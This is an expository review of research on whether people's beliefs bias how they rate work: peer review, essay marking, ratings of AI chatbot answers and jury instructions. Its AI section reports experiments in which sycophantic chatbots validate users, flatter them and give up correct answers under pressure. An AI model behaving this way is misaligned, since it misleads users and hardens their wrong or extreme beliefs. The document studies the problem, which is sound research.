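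Referees can give one version of a paper higher marks and report fewer of its errors even when the findings are the same. Povl Riis, a former editor of a Danish medical journal, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian referees received a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version higher and missed more of its planted errors. Their beliefs about the subject can't explain that difference, so higher marks and fewer reported errors don't prove that beliefs influenced the referees.

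The same problem of interpretation affects work in psychology. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, used dummy submissions in a field experiment to test how referees respond to a study's originality and to the statistical significance of its main result. A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely when there is no real effect. Since a significant result can support or contradict a referee's opinion, the experiment tested for a preference for certain kinds of study, not for an effect of referees' beliefs.

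The preference for positive results looks weaker in real submissions. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports that papers with positive results had 1.3 times the odds of publication, after adjustment for the papers' characteristics and quality. The uncertainty range was 0.87 to 1.96, so there may be no preference, or one that nearly doubles the odds. In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023), an analysis of journal submissions, referees were more favourable to papers with statistically significant results. However, editors were more likely to reject papers with only just significant results before sending them to referees, and peer review as a whole had little effect on the mix of results. Real papers differ in many ways besides their findings, so neither analysis can replace an experiment. But a bias in referees' scores may not carry over fully to the journal's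 decisions.

### Referees whose side is known

To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter has to know what each referee believes and include referees who disagree. Two of the older experiments come close to doing this.

Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) asked more and less liberal psychologists to review a report comparing the mental health of student activists with that of other students, and varied which group came out as healthier. Referees were more lenient about the methods when they liked the conclusion. Their general politics, unlike the behaviourists' views on rewards, didn't depend on any knowledge of the research question, so expertise is a less convincing justification for the difference. But general politics are only a rough guide to what somebody believes about the mental health of activists.

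In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Koehler first studied 297 scientists in training, then scientists with directly opposed beliefs about extrasensory perception (ESP), such as telepathy. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler took names from the mailing lists of parapsychological and sceptical organisations and wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied.

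Each scientist evaluated a hypothetical ganzfeld experiment, in which a person under mild sensory deprivation tries to identify a picture that someone in another room is looking at. Koehler varied the result, for or against ESP, and separately varied the quality of the methods. The better versions, for example, had sounder procedures for choosing pictures at random and keeping the two people apart. The four answers about gun licensing have the same two-factor design. Some of the parapsychologists were shown only the methods, good or bad, and no result.

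Both camps gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. The sceptics rated negative results higher, so a general preference for positive findings can't explain their ratings. A hidden advantage in one version can't explain the pattern either, because the two camps favoured opposite versions. Koehler's survey is therefore better evidence of a belief effect among experts than Mahoney's experiment or the far larger one in orthopaedics.

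The sceptics' ratings depended on the result somewhat more than the parapsychologists' did, although the difference was only marginally significant. Letting the result affect a rating isn't necessarily a fault, and Koehler accepted that a Bayesian might defend it.

Most of the scientists' written comments were negative, and the good experiments didn't get significantly fewer negative comments than the bad ones. Parapsychologists criticised both about equally. The sceptics, whose ratings showed more sign of being influenced by their beliefs, criticised the good experiments less than the bad. This result comes from very few people, but it is a little like Deans-Browne and Singmann's finding that readers with strong beliefs may be quite good at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

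Koehler's survey has its own weaknesses. Roughly 10 or 12 scientists answered each version. Around two thirds of the people contacted didn't answer, and those who did may have cared more about the subject than their colleagues. They also knew that the experiment was hypothetical and that no publication depended on their verdict, whereas Mahoney's referees thought they were deciding whether a real paper would be published.

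A more direct approach is to ask each person for a prediction before showing them the research. Masnick and Zimmerman did this with 94 participants in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*. Participants rated a study's methods more highly when its result confirmed their prediction. They also found such results more important, interesting and obvious. Recording beliefs first takes little effort, and would have removed much of the doubt about Mahoney's experiment.

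### Does expertise reduce the effect?

None of these experiments compared experts and laypeople on the same manuscript, so the effect of expertise itself remains unmeasured. Mahoney's gap in methods scores was about 0.8 standard deviations, while Ditto and colleagues' average for political bias was about half a standard deviation. This comparison is crude because the referees and the political partisans judged very different things, and the uncertainty around Mahoney's figure easily includes the lower one. But it gives no reason to think that referees are much less biased than other people.

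Ditto (2015), in *Political Bias is Tenacious*, argues that knowledge and intelligence don't necessarily protect people from bias, and may instead make them better at defending views they already hold. This is plausible for referees, who know many legitimate objections to almost any study. An expert who dislikes a result can find a respectable reason to reject it, while a layperson might only feel that something is wrong.

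Two findings also hint that experts can hold their beliefs in check. The first comes from Mahoney's ambiguous versions. Referees who read a discussion on the behaviourist side scored the methods no higher than those who read the opposite discussion (2.5 against 2.7), and if anything they were keener to reject the paper. One complained that the conclusions were "at best inconclusive", even though those conclusions favoured the behaviourists. By contrast, Deans-Browne and Singmann's lay readers rated practically the same statements differently when the conclusion changed. Mahoney's referees may have judged the data and ignored how the discussion interpreted it. But with groups of only 13 and 14 referees, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the recommendations were already so low that they had little room to fall.

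The second hint is from Koehler, who found that agreement influenced specific technical judgements, such as whether the randomisation was adequate, less than general ones, such as the overall quality of the methods. A precise question may leave a referee less freedom to answer according to belief. But asking separate questions isn't enough by itself. Among Mahoney's referees who saw a clear result, scores for methods and for the final recommendation correlated at 0.94, so the two questions yielded almost the same information.

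Experts' beliefs may also affect the research they produce, though the best-known recent evidence for this is shaky. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams against it. In an earlier version of the paper, Borjas and Breznau also reported that other participants rated the methods of teams with strong views on either side lower. But Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the link between ideology and findings to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 contradictory results from four teams.

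Where experts do have an advantage is probably in recognising bad work. Boudreau describes a 1998 experiment by Baxt and colleagues, who planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a fake paper and sent it to the referees of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who replied failed to mention 68 percent of the major errors, yet only 15 of them recommended acceptance. They had usually seen enough to reach the right verdict. (Some may have noticed more than they wrote down, and the same goes for the referees in the other experiments: a referee who likes a paper might spot a mistake and not think it worth reporting.)

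Boudreau concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking good ones. If the same is true of AI answers, hiring expert raters would help more when one answer contains serious mistakes than when two competent answers reach opposite conclusions.

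## Whether teachers mark essays by their politics

Marking essays resembles rating AI answers more than refereeing papers does. Teachers read many short texts, often on questions they have opinions about, and score them for evidence, reasoning and clarity. American university teachers also lean Democratic. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) matched staff at 33 state universities to voter records and found that, at the average university, 41 percent were Democrats and 12 percent Republicans. If these teachers marked essays the way ordinary readers rate political arguments, conservative students should get lower grades for the same work.

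### Two experiments with instructors

The experiment closest to this question is Musgrave and Rom's *Fair and Balanced?* (2015), which Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne describe in *Do professors favor liberal students?* (2024). Instructors marked answers to political essay questions, each strongly supporting either the Republican or the Democratic Party, and were told whether the student was a Republican or a Democrat. Woodzicka and colleagues list the experiment among those in which liberal instructors generally didn't give conservative students lower grades or liberal students higher ones.

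This result is very different from Deans-Browne and Singmann's, whose readers gave agreement more weight than quality. But Woodzicka and colleagues suspect that stating a student's party so openly made the instructors wary. Anyone who reads that an essay's author is a Republican can guess what the experimenter is looking for. If so, the result shows that instructors can mark fairly when they think somebody is checking, but it is weaker evidence of how they ordinarily mark.

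Woodzicka and colleagues therefore tried a subtler cue. They showed 98 professors a short biography of an invented student, Olivia O'Connor, with one of two photographs. One showed her with pink streaks in her hair, a nose ring and a colourful crocheted top, and the other showed her in pearls and business clothes, with her brown hair in a bun. All the professors read the same essay, a passable but flawed case for keeping university dining halls open all night, and rated its logic from 1 to 6.

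The professors thought the pink-haired student was more liberal, but only by 0.6 points on a six-point scale. The photograph made no significant difference to their logic ratings. The 25 conservative professors gave the essay an average of 4.17 with the brown-haired photograph and 3.56 with the pink-haired one, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in so small a group. The liberal professors rated the essay about the same with either photograph.

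The experiment split roughly 73 liberal professors between two photographs, which gave it only about an even chance of detecting a bias of half a standard deviation, the average that Ditto and colleagues found for political bias. The weak cue made detection harder still. The essay was about the opening hours of dining halls, so it contained no political position for the professors to agree or disagree with. The experiment therefore tested whether they favour a certain kind of student. Anonymous marking would remove that cue but not an opinion in the text, and the opinion is what matters when someone rates an AI answer.

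### What Republican and Democratic professors do differently

A much larger study, *Partisan Grading* (Bar and Zussman, 2012), used real grades from the College of Arts and Sciences at an elite American university between 2000 and 2004. Bar and Zussman looked up the professors' parties in the county's voter register and analysed 59,874 grades from 390 Democrats and 27 Republicans.

| | Democratic professors | Republican professors |
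|---|---|---|
| Share of grades below C | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Share of grades at A+ | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Gap between white and Black students, allowing for SAT scores | 0.27 points | 0.42 points |

The gaps are in grade points, where an A+ is 4.3 and each step, such as from A to A+, is about 0.3.

Republican professors gave more very high and very low grades than Democrats did. To check that Republicans hadn't simply attracted different students, Bar and Zussman compared the grades the same student received from professors of each party, allowing for differences between departments. A student with an SAT score of 700, the lowest in the sample, could expect a grade 0.54 points lower from a Republican than from a Democrat, while a student with a perfect 1,600 could expect one 0.30 points higher. By the same kind of comparison, the gap between white and Black students was 0.22 points wider in Republicans'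 classes.

It would be easy to read this as proof that professors mark by their politics, and in a sense they may. But the data contain nothing about what the students believed or wrote. The grades came from every kind of course, including natural sciences, and each one covered a whole semester's work. (Woodzicka and colleagues cite the study as evidence that liberal instructors don't penalise conservative students, which it can't show either, for the same reason.)

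If SAT scores are a fair guide to quality, a professor who spreads grades more widely has a larger *q*, the reward for quality in the formula for ratings. This difference in marking style can exist without any belief effect. The racial gap is harder to interpret because, as Bar and Zussman point out, we can't tell from the data whether Republicans mark Black students too low, Democrats mark them too high, or both. We also can't tell whether marking is responsible at all, since professors of the two parties may teach differently or give their time to different students.

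Professors' disagreement with students' opinions could conceivably explain part of the racial gap, since Black Americans are on average well to the left of white Americans. But women and Hispanic students also lean left of their counterparts, and for them Bar and Zussman found practically no difference between the two parties' professors.

Kates, Paulsen and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Grade Gap*, found that even within the same course, students with a similar understanding can get widely varying marks from different graders, because the graders interpret the same range of marks differently. For AI developers, this is mainly a problem when raters give scores, because a harsh rater and a generous one should still agree on which of two answers is better.

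### Whether conservative students get lower grades

*Is Collegiate Political Correctness Fake News?* (Woessner, Maranto and Thompson, 2019) compared students' grades with their politics, using surveys of 7,207 American students in their first and fourth years of college. Liberal students reported higher college grades than conservatives, even after allowing for SAT scores, demographics and family background, although conservatives had reported higher grades in high school. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, in *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don’t Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, puts the college gap at less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

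Some or all of this small gap may have nothing to do with marking. According to Inside Higher Ed, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2005) found that conservative students more often chose subjects like economics and business, where students of all political views get lower grades. Once they allowed for such differences, they found no widespread link between politics and grades. The exception was that liberal students seemed to do worse in some of the subjects that conservatives favour, which is the opposite of the usual complaint.

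A small gap in overall grades could also hide a large penalty on a few essays. Suppose one course in ten asks for political opinions, and professors in those courses mark conservatives down by half a grade point. That would be seriously unfair to those students, but it would lower their overall average by only 0.05 points.

Students can also avoid the penalty, if there is one. Piper (2019) describes a survey, commissioned by the conservative news site The College Fix, in which nearly three-quarters of Republican-leaning students said they had withheld political views in class for fear of a lower grade. The survey doesn't show that the fear was justified. But professors can't mark down opinions that students never express, so grades reveal less about professors' political bias when students hide their views. Students' choice of courses has a similar effect. Baum and colleagues found that students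 who arrive as liberals take more courses from Democratic instructors, and conservatives take more from Republicans, especially once they can choose electives.

Burmila (2021) reviewed the research on several such accusations in *Liberal Bias in the College Classroom: A Review of the Evidence (or Lack Thereof)*. Woodzicka and colleagues cite the review to support their view that there is little evidence that professors penalise conservative students. That seems a fair description of the published findings, and it makes a large, general penalty unlikely. But a penalty confined to openly political essays could go undetected, because it would barely change average grades. Experiments in which researchers supply the essays avoid this problem and the problem of students hiding their views, so Musgrave and Rom's result deserves more weight than its age might suggest.

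### Why marking might be less affected

Teachers' marks can also be biased by who the pupil is. In *Teacher Bias in Assessments by Student Ascribed Status*, Gil-Hernández, Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,717 trainee teachers in Spain, who gave essays better marks when the pupil was a girl or had highbrow cultural tastes. In *Discrimination in Grading*, Hanna and Linden (2012) randomly assigned details about the child to exam papers in India. Teachers marked papers labelled as lower-caste 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. That is far smaller than the half a standard deviation for political bias, but the comparison is loose because caste is a fact about the child, while a political claim is part of the essay and a teacher might think it false.

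Al-Gharbi thinks professors have little reason to punish undergraduates for their opinions. They dislike arguing over grades, and a student with an unexpectedly low mark may complain, involve parents or write a bad teaching evaluation. Many professors therefore mark generously. They also find it easy to put a student's politics down to youth and inexperience. Al-Gharbi expects more discrimination in peer review and hiring, where the disagreements are between colleagues who can damage each other's reputations and remain in the field for decades.

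Low stakes alone can't be what keeps marking fair. Participants in Deans-Browne and Singmann's argument-rating experiments had even less at stake than a professor reading an undergraduate essay, since they would never meet whoever wrote the arguments, but agreeing with an argument still changed their ratings a great deal. Accountability is a more promising explanation, because those participants never had to justify a rating to anyone, while a professor may have to defend a grade to the student who received it. Al-Gharbi doesn't test either explanation. If accountability is the reason, the professors' fairness may not carry over to AI raters, because nobody complains when a rater marks an answer down unfairly.

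Professional norms may matter too. Rom (2020), in *Should Political Science Professors Remain Non-partisan in the Classroom?*, interviewed political scientists around the United States about how they teach and grade. They all professed neutrality, and some counted it a success if "the students can't guess my partisanship". Their professional association's ethics guide also calls for neutrality. Rom believes they are sincere, and they may well be, but Mahoney's referees also had a duty to be fair. Political scientists may also be unusually careful because they discuss partisan questions for a living. Woodzicka and colleagues note that many studies of political bias in marking concern political science courses, which are only a small part of what universities teach.

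### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. A teacher using one judges several specific things about an essay before, or instead of, giving an overall verdict. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, the education researcher David Quinn describes an experiment on whether rubrics reduce racial bias. Teachers assessed a piece of second-grade writing that Quinn presented as the work of either a Black or a white child. When they rated on a general scale whether the writing was up to grade level, the version attributed to a white child did better by 4.7 percentage points. The difference almost disappeared when they used a rubric with specific criteria.

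Of all the explanations for fair marking, teachers' use of criteria has the best experimental support, but those experiments tested for racial bias. A teacher who concentrates on the criteria can ignore a child's race because it isn't one of them. An opinion is harder to ignore because it is part of the text being marked. For an essay on gun licensing, a criterion like "cites at least two sources" leaves very little room for a teacher's beliefs, while "uses convincing evidence" leaves almost as much as an overall score does. But counting sources measures less, since an essay can cite two worthless ones.

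Separate criteria don't guarantee separate judgements either, as Mahoney's referees showed. Woodzicka and colleagues asked professors separately whether the argument supported the conclusion, whether the evidence was logical and whether the whole was coherent or persuasive. The answers were so consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77 between the three questions) that the professors seem to have given much the same verdict on each.

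A better test of rubrics would assign them at random and vary the opinion in the essay. In *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?*, a 2026 conference paper, 631 French teachers marked a pupil's essay under a name that suggested either French or North African origin, and a random subset of the teachers used a rubric. A similar study could replace the two names with opposite conclusions about immigration and recruit teachers who hold each view. This would show whether a rubric can limit the effect of teachers' beliefs on their marks as well as the effect of prejudice.

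## Whether people rate AI answers higher when they agree with them

An AI answer can agree with the user who asked the question, the rater who scores the answer, or both. Nearly all the direct evidence on AI answers comes from people rating replies to their own messages, so the user and the rater are the same person.

### Choices in real preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, checked choices that raters had already made for signs that they favored answers they agreed with. They used part of hh-rlhf, a public collection of preference data from Anthropic, in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of two answers. The workers were paid, but they were rating answers to their own messages.

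Sharma and colleagues labelled the answers with features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight according to how well it predicts the raters' choices. The model adds the weights of the features that favour answer A and subtracts those that favour answer B. If the total is *t*, the probability that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). Two answers that differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.2 would therefore split the choices 55 to 45, compared with 50–50 if the feature had no influence.

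The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not been fitted to. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72 percent, so the regression's features captured most of what the much larger model could predict. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features.

The link between agreement and higher ratings is a correlation in old data. An answer that confirms a user's correct belief is also accurate, so raters may prefer it for its agreement or its accuracy. A regression can separate these two effects only as well as its other features measure quality.

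*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) handles this problem more carefully, using a grading method that takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. It analyzes hh-rlhf and two other collections, one of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the difference varied between collections, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So some of the apparent preference for agreement was probably a preference for correct answers. The rest seems to vary with the subject and with how the developer collected the ratings.

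Sharma and colleagues also found that people preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user, to a correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Some of those people may not have known the right answer. In that case they were misled by good writing, and their own beliefs need not have played any part.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

An experimenter can avoid most of these difficulties by deciding at random whether a chatbot agrees. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this with 3,285 people, and *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans chatted with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to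 validate their views, one with a chatbot instructed to question their views and suggest other perspectives, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A fourth group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added chatbots from other companies.

People preferred chatbots that agreed with them and chose to talk to those chatbots more often. They also saw them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to take a side.

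The samples contained roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so a general preference for one side's arguments can't easily explain the result. The participants can be partly excused because each saw only their own conversation. That isn't enough to distinguish a chatbot that flatters everyone from one that has weighed the evidence and reached the same conclusion as the participant. But this doesn't make the ratings any more useful to a developer who wants to know which chatbot is fair.

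Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked participants directly about the quality of AI replies to personal conflicts. In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined behavior. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a validating or disapproving chatbot over eight rounds.

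In all three experiments, participants rated the quality of the validating replies higher, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 9 to 15 percent. They were also about 13 percent more willing to return with similar questions, and many described the validating chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The two kinds of reply weren't equally good, so these gaps don't measure the effect of belief alone. However, the disapproving replies were probably better, since they matched the forum's verdict and more often considered the other person's point of view. If so, validation raised ratings by more than these gaps. The lack of a neutral reply for comparison is a bigger problem, because participants may have been marking down disapproval more than rewarding approval. Cheng and colleagues left it out partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

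In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot was built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. One version supported whatever the student said, one opposed it, and a balanced version offered an argument for and an argument against. On a seven-point trust scale, which included questions about whether the advice seemed credible and objective, the balanced chatbot averaged 5.49, the supportive one 5.17 and the opposing one 4.56.

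The balanced chatbot's lead over the supportive one was small enough to be chance, but both were clearly ahead of the opposing one. So, at least on this fairly unemotional topic, a chatbot could earn students' trust without taking their side, as long as it didn't always oppose them. Some of the distrust of the opposing chatbot was reasonable, because it sometimes changed sides when students changed their minds, and two students complained that it seemed inconsistent.

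Although the students' ratings showed distrust of the opposing chatbot, 59 percent of those who talked to it changed their position, compared with 31 percent of those who talked to the balanced one. Several also praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning.

### A version told to put accuracy first

Developers want a model to disagree when the user is wrong, not just for the sake of disagreeing. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to studying this by making four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

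The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version agreed first and raised doubts gently. The strongly sycophantic version was told never to say the user was wrong. The default version had no added instructions.

Before letting anyone use the four versions, Naveed and Fain ran them through standard tests:

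| Version | Correct on general-knowledge questions | Still correct after repeated challenges | Replies that validated the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions. All four versions had about the same knowledge, but the objective version was far better at keeping a correct answer when a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong one.

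Two hundred Americans then discussed three policies with one of the versions: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the conversation on five-point scales. The objective version scored 0.78 points below the default for treating their viewpoint respectfully, 0.64 below for overall satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust in its information and reasoning. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

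The ratings suggest that a developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the one most resistant to pressure. They don't show that people preferred the less accurate model because it was less accurate. Accuracy was measured in a separate test, and the three policy questions have no agreed answers.

A further 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. People with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. But when another AI model graded the emails without knowing which version had helped, the final quality hardly differed. The objective version also didn't change more minds in the policy discussions, where people shifted their ratings about 37 percent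 of the time whichever version they had. People lost confidence in their opinion more often with the objective version (in 14 percent of discussions, against 4 percent with the default), although this result was less certain than the ratings. For these short and easy tasks, users who disliked the objective version didn't obviously lose anything by preferring another.

### Agreement or tone?

The objective version was also brisker in tone. It was told to "Skip unnecessary praise and filler", while the strongly sycophantic version was told to be warm. Users who rated the objective version lower may have disliked its tone rather than its opinions. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell which, because their prompts changed both at once.

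The belief effect is about the position an answer takes, so it matters whether people want politeness or agreement. A developer could make an accurate model friendlier without making it less accurate, but that won't be enough if people want it to agree with them.

The best evidence on this comes from one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which 804 people read replies that either approved or disapproved, written in either a warm, human-sounding style or a neutral, machine-like one. Approval raised quality ratings by 0.64 points. Style did not significantly affect them, either on its own or by changing the effect of approval. The only exception among the ratings was trust in the model's integrity, which approval seemed to affect less when the reply was warm.

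Other findings support this. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust. People can also tell agreement from enthusiasm when asked about each. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy. The two kinds differed by 2.2 standard deviations in how uncritically they seemed to agree, but by only about half a standard deviation in how excited they seemed.

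So tone alone probably doesn't explain why people favour chatbots that agree with them. But approval of someone's behaviour is more personal than agreement about plastic bags. Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of a sycophantic chat about politics: facts that favour the user's side, and validation without facts. The facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the chat enjoyable. People may therefore rate agreeing answers higher partly because they enjoy being told they are right, and that pleasure could vanish when the answer is addressed to somebody else.

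### More agreement doesn't keep winning

The most sycophantic chatbot did not get the best ratings in two studies that compared extra sycophancy with a default model, which suggests that users don't simply reward agreement. Participants in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the default for respect, satisfaction or trust. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small gain.

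Conlon and Schwardmann had far more data, from 1,500 participants who each faced ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then for some of the decisions talked to a chatbot before choosing. The ordinary chatbot supported the participant's leaning with 62 percent of its arguments, and a more sycophantic version did so with 77 percent.

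Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.03. They were also a little less keen to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The change in model had a larger effect than the extra sycophancy, with participants rating a newer model 0.18 points more useful than an older one.

The experiments used different scales, but they can be roughly compared by expressing each gap as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating:

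| Experiment | Comparison | What people rated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Validating over disapproving | Quality | 8 to 15% |
| Song and colleagues | Supportive over opposing | Trust | 10% |
| Naveed and Fain | Default over objective | Trust | 13% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic over default | Usefulness | −2% |

People rate a chatbot that mostly agrees with them about a tenth of the scale higher than one that often disagrees. Agreement beyond that doesn't raise the rating further. The 2024 study of political arguments by Deans-Browne and colleagues implies a gap in ratings of 13 percent for readers with mild views and 39 percent for those at the extremes. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the AI figures don't look unusual next to the older ones.

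Default models are already very agreeable, which probably explains the ceiling. When choosing between two positions, Naveed and Fain's default version agreed with the user 72 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the subject, compared with about 50 percent for an even-handed model. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that companies have already found roughly the level of agreement users like best. They also warn that most decisions in their study didn't touch on people's identities, and that agreement could matter more in politics.

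### A slant that both parties see

These findings suggest that people are poor judges of a chatbot that shares their views, though a much larger study seems at first to contradict this. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements of which way the answers leaned. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, people saw nearly every model's answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

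Democrats, in other words, noticed a lean in their own direction. If people always took agreement for neutrality, they wouldn't have.

Republicans and Democrats can agree that an AI answer leans left even if their political beliefs distort how they see it. Suppose an answer has a leftward lean of *s* that everyone can see, and that political belief makes Republicans see it as *b* further left and Democrats as *b* further right. Republicans will report a lean of *s* + *b* and Democrats *s* − *b*, so both will call the answer left-leaning as long as *s* is bigger than *b*. If *s* is 2 and *b* is 1, for instance, Republicans will see three times as much slant as Democrats do. Agreement on the direction therefore limits how large the distortion can be, but it doesn't show that there is none or rule out a mistake that both parties make.

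Raters can recognise an answer's political slant and still judge its quality unfairly. A supporter of gun licensing may see that an answer leans left and still consider it the better answer because they agree with the left about guns. Readers have to notice an answer's position before they can reward it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mainly asked about slant, so their result is compatible with raters' beliefs having a large effect on quality ratings, a small one or none.

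They did find that instructing the models to be neutral made them seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and raised users' reported satisfaction. This is encouraging for developers and fits the students' trust in the balanced chatbot. But Republicans would also be happier with a left-leaning answer that moved towards the centre if they simply preferred answers closer to their own beliefs. To separate a preference for fairness from a preference for agreement, one would have to look at people whose views the answers moved away from, in this case mostly Democrats.

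The difference from Rathje and colleagues' findings may come from the task. Their participants talked with a single chatbot that had adapted to them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants compared two answers side by side, neither written for them, and had to say which way each leaned. Slant is probably easier to notice when people can compare answers and are asked about it. If so, a developer could learn something by asking raters about slant separately from quality, which fits Coyne's advice to rate each dimension on its own.

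### Raters who read other people's chats

Paid raters who judge answers to strangers' prompts differ from nearly everyone in these experiments, because an answer can agree with the user or the rater but not both. If a gun club member who opposes licensing asks about it and a rater who supports licensing scores the reply, an answer against licensing agrees with the user but not with the rater. This can't happen when users rate their own chats, because the user and the rater are the same person.

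No clean experiment has yet tested whether people rate AI answers higher when they agree with them but somebody else asked the question. Cheng and colleagues used other people's dilemmas in two of their studies, but asked participants to imagine the dilemmas were their own. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants read answers to prompts that mostly weren't theirs, but rated the answers' slant rather than their quality. Ali and colleagues' raters scored the quality of such answers, but the analysis didn't record which side each answer took. None of these studies had raters from both camps score strong and weak AI answers on each side of a question somebody else had asked.

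The closest indirect evidence comes from Deans-Browne and Singmann, whose participants favoured arguments they agreed with even though nobody was flattering them. AI answers about abortion or gun control are similar to those arguments, so paid raters probably also favour answers they agree with, unless their instructions or working conditions prevent it.

Outside raters have less reason than users to favour answers that take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues used verdicts from Reddit users who were strangers to the people in each dispute and readily judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models, given 2,000 posts of the same kind, sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. Outside raters might well have marked many of those replies down. But on a political question, they would bring their own opinions to the task, whether or not the user shared them.

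## Whether instructions work, as tested on juries

The easiest remedy to try for biased ratings is to tell raters to set aside their own opinions. Courts have used much the same remedy for well over a century. When a witness mentions something the jury shouldn't have heard, such as the defendant's criminal record, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it and the trial continues.

Juries make a useful test because a researcher can compare the same judgement with and without the unwanted influence, whereas nobody can remove a person's views on abortion to see how they would rate an essay without them. The researcher writes up an invented trial and randomly assigns participants, known as mock jurors, to three groups. The first never hears about the defendant's criminal record, the second hears about it, and the third hears about it and is told to ignore it. The instruction has worked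 completely if the third group convicts as often as the first, and has had no effect if it convicts as often as the second.

American courts presume that jurors follow the judge's instructions. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* traces this presumption to 1880 and quotes a recent case in which the Supreme Court relied on it. Many judges have disbelieved it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson wrote that all practising lawyers knew it to be "unmitigated fiction".

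### How much of the influence an instruction removes

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), the main review of the experiments, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence (evidence that the law doesn't allow the jury to use) moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Steblay and colleagues described the remaining effect as small but robust. They also found that evidence had extra influence when a lawyer objected to it and the judge allowed it, presumably because the dispute drew attention to it.

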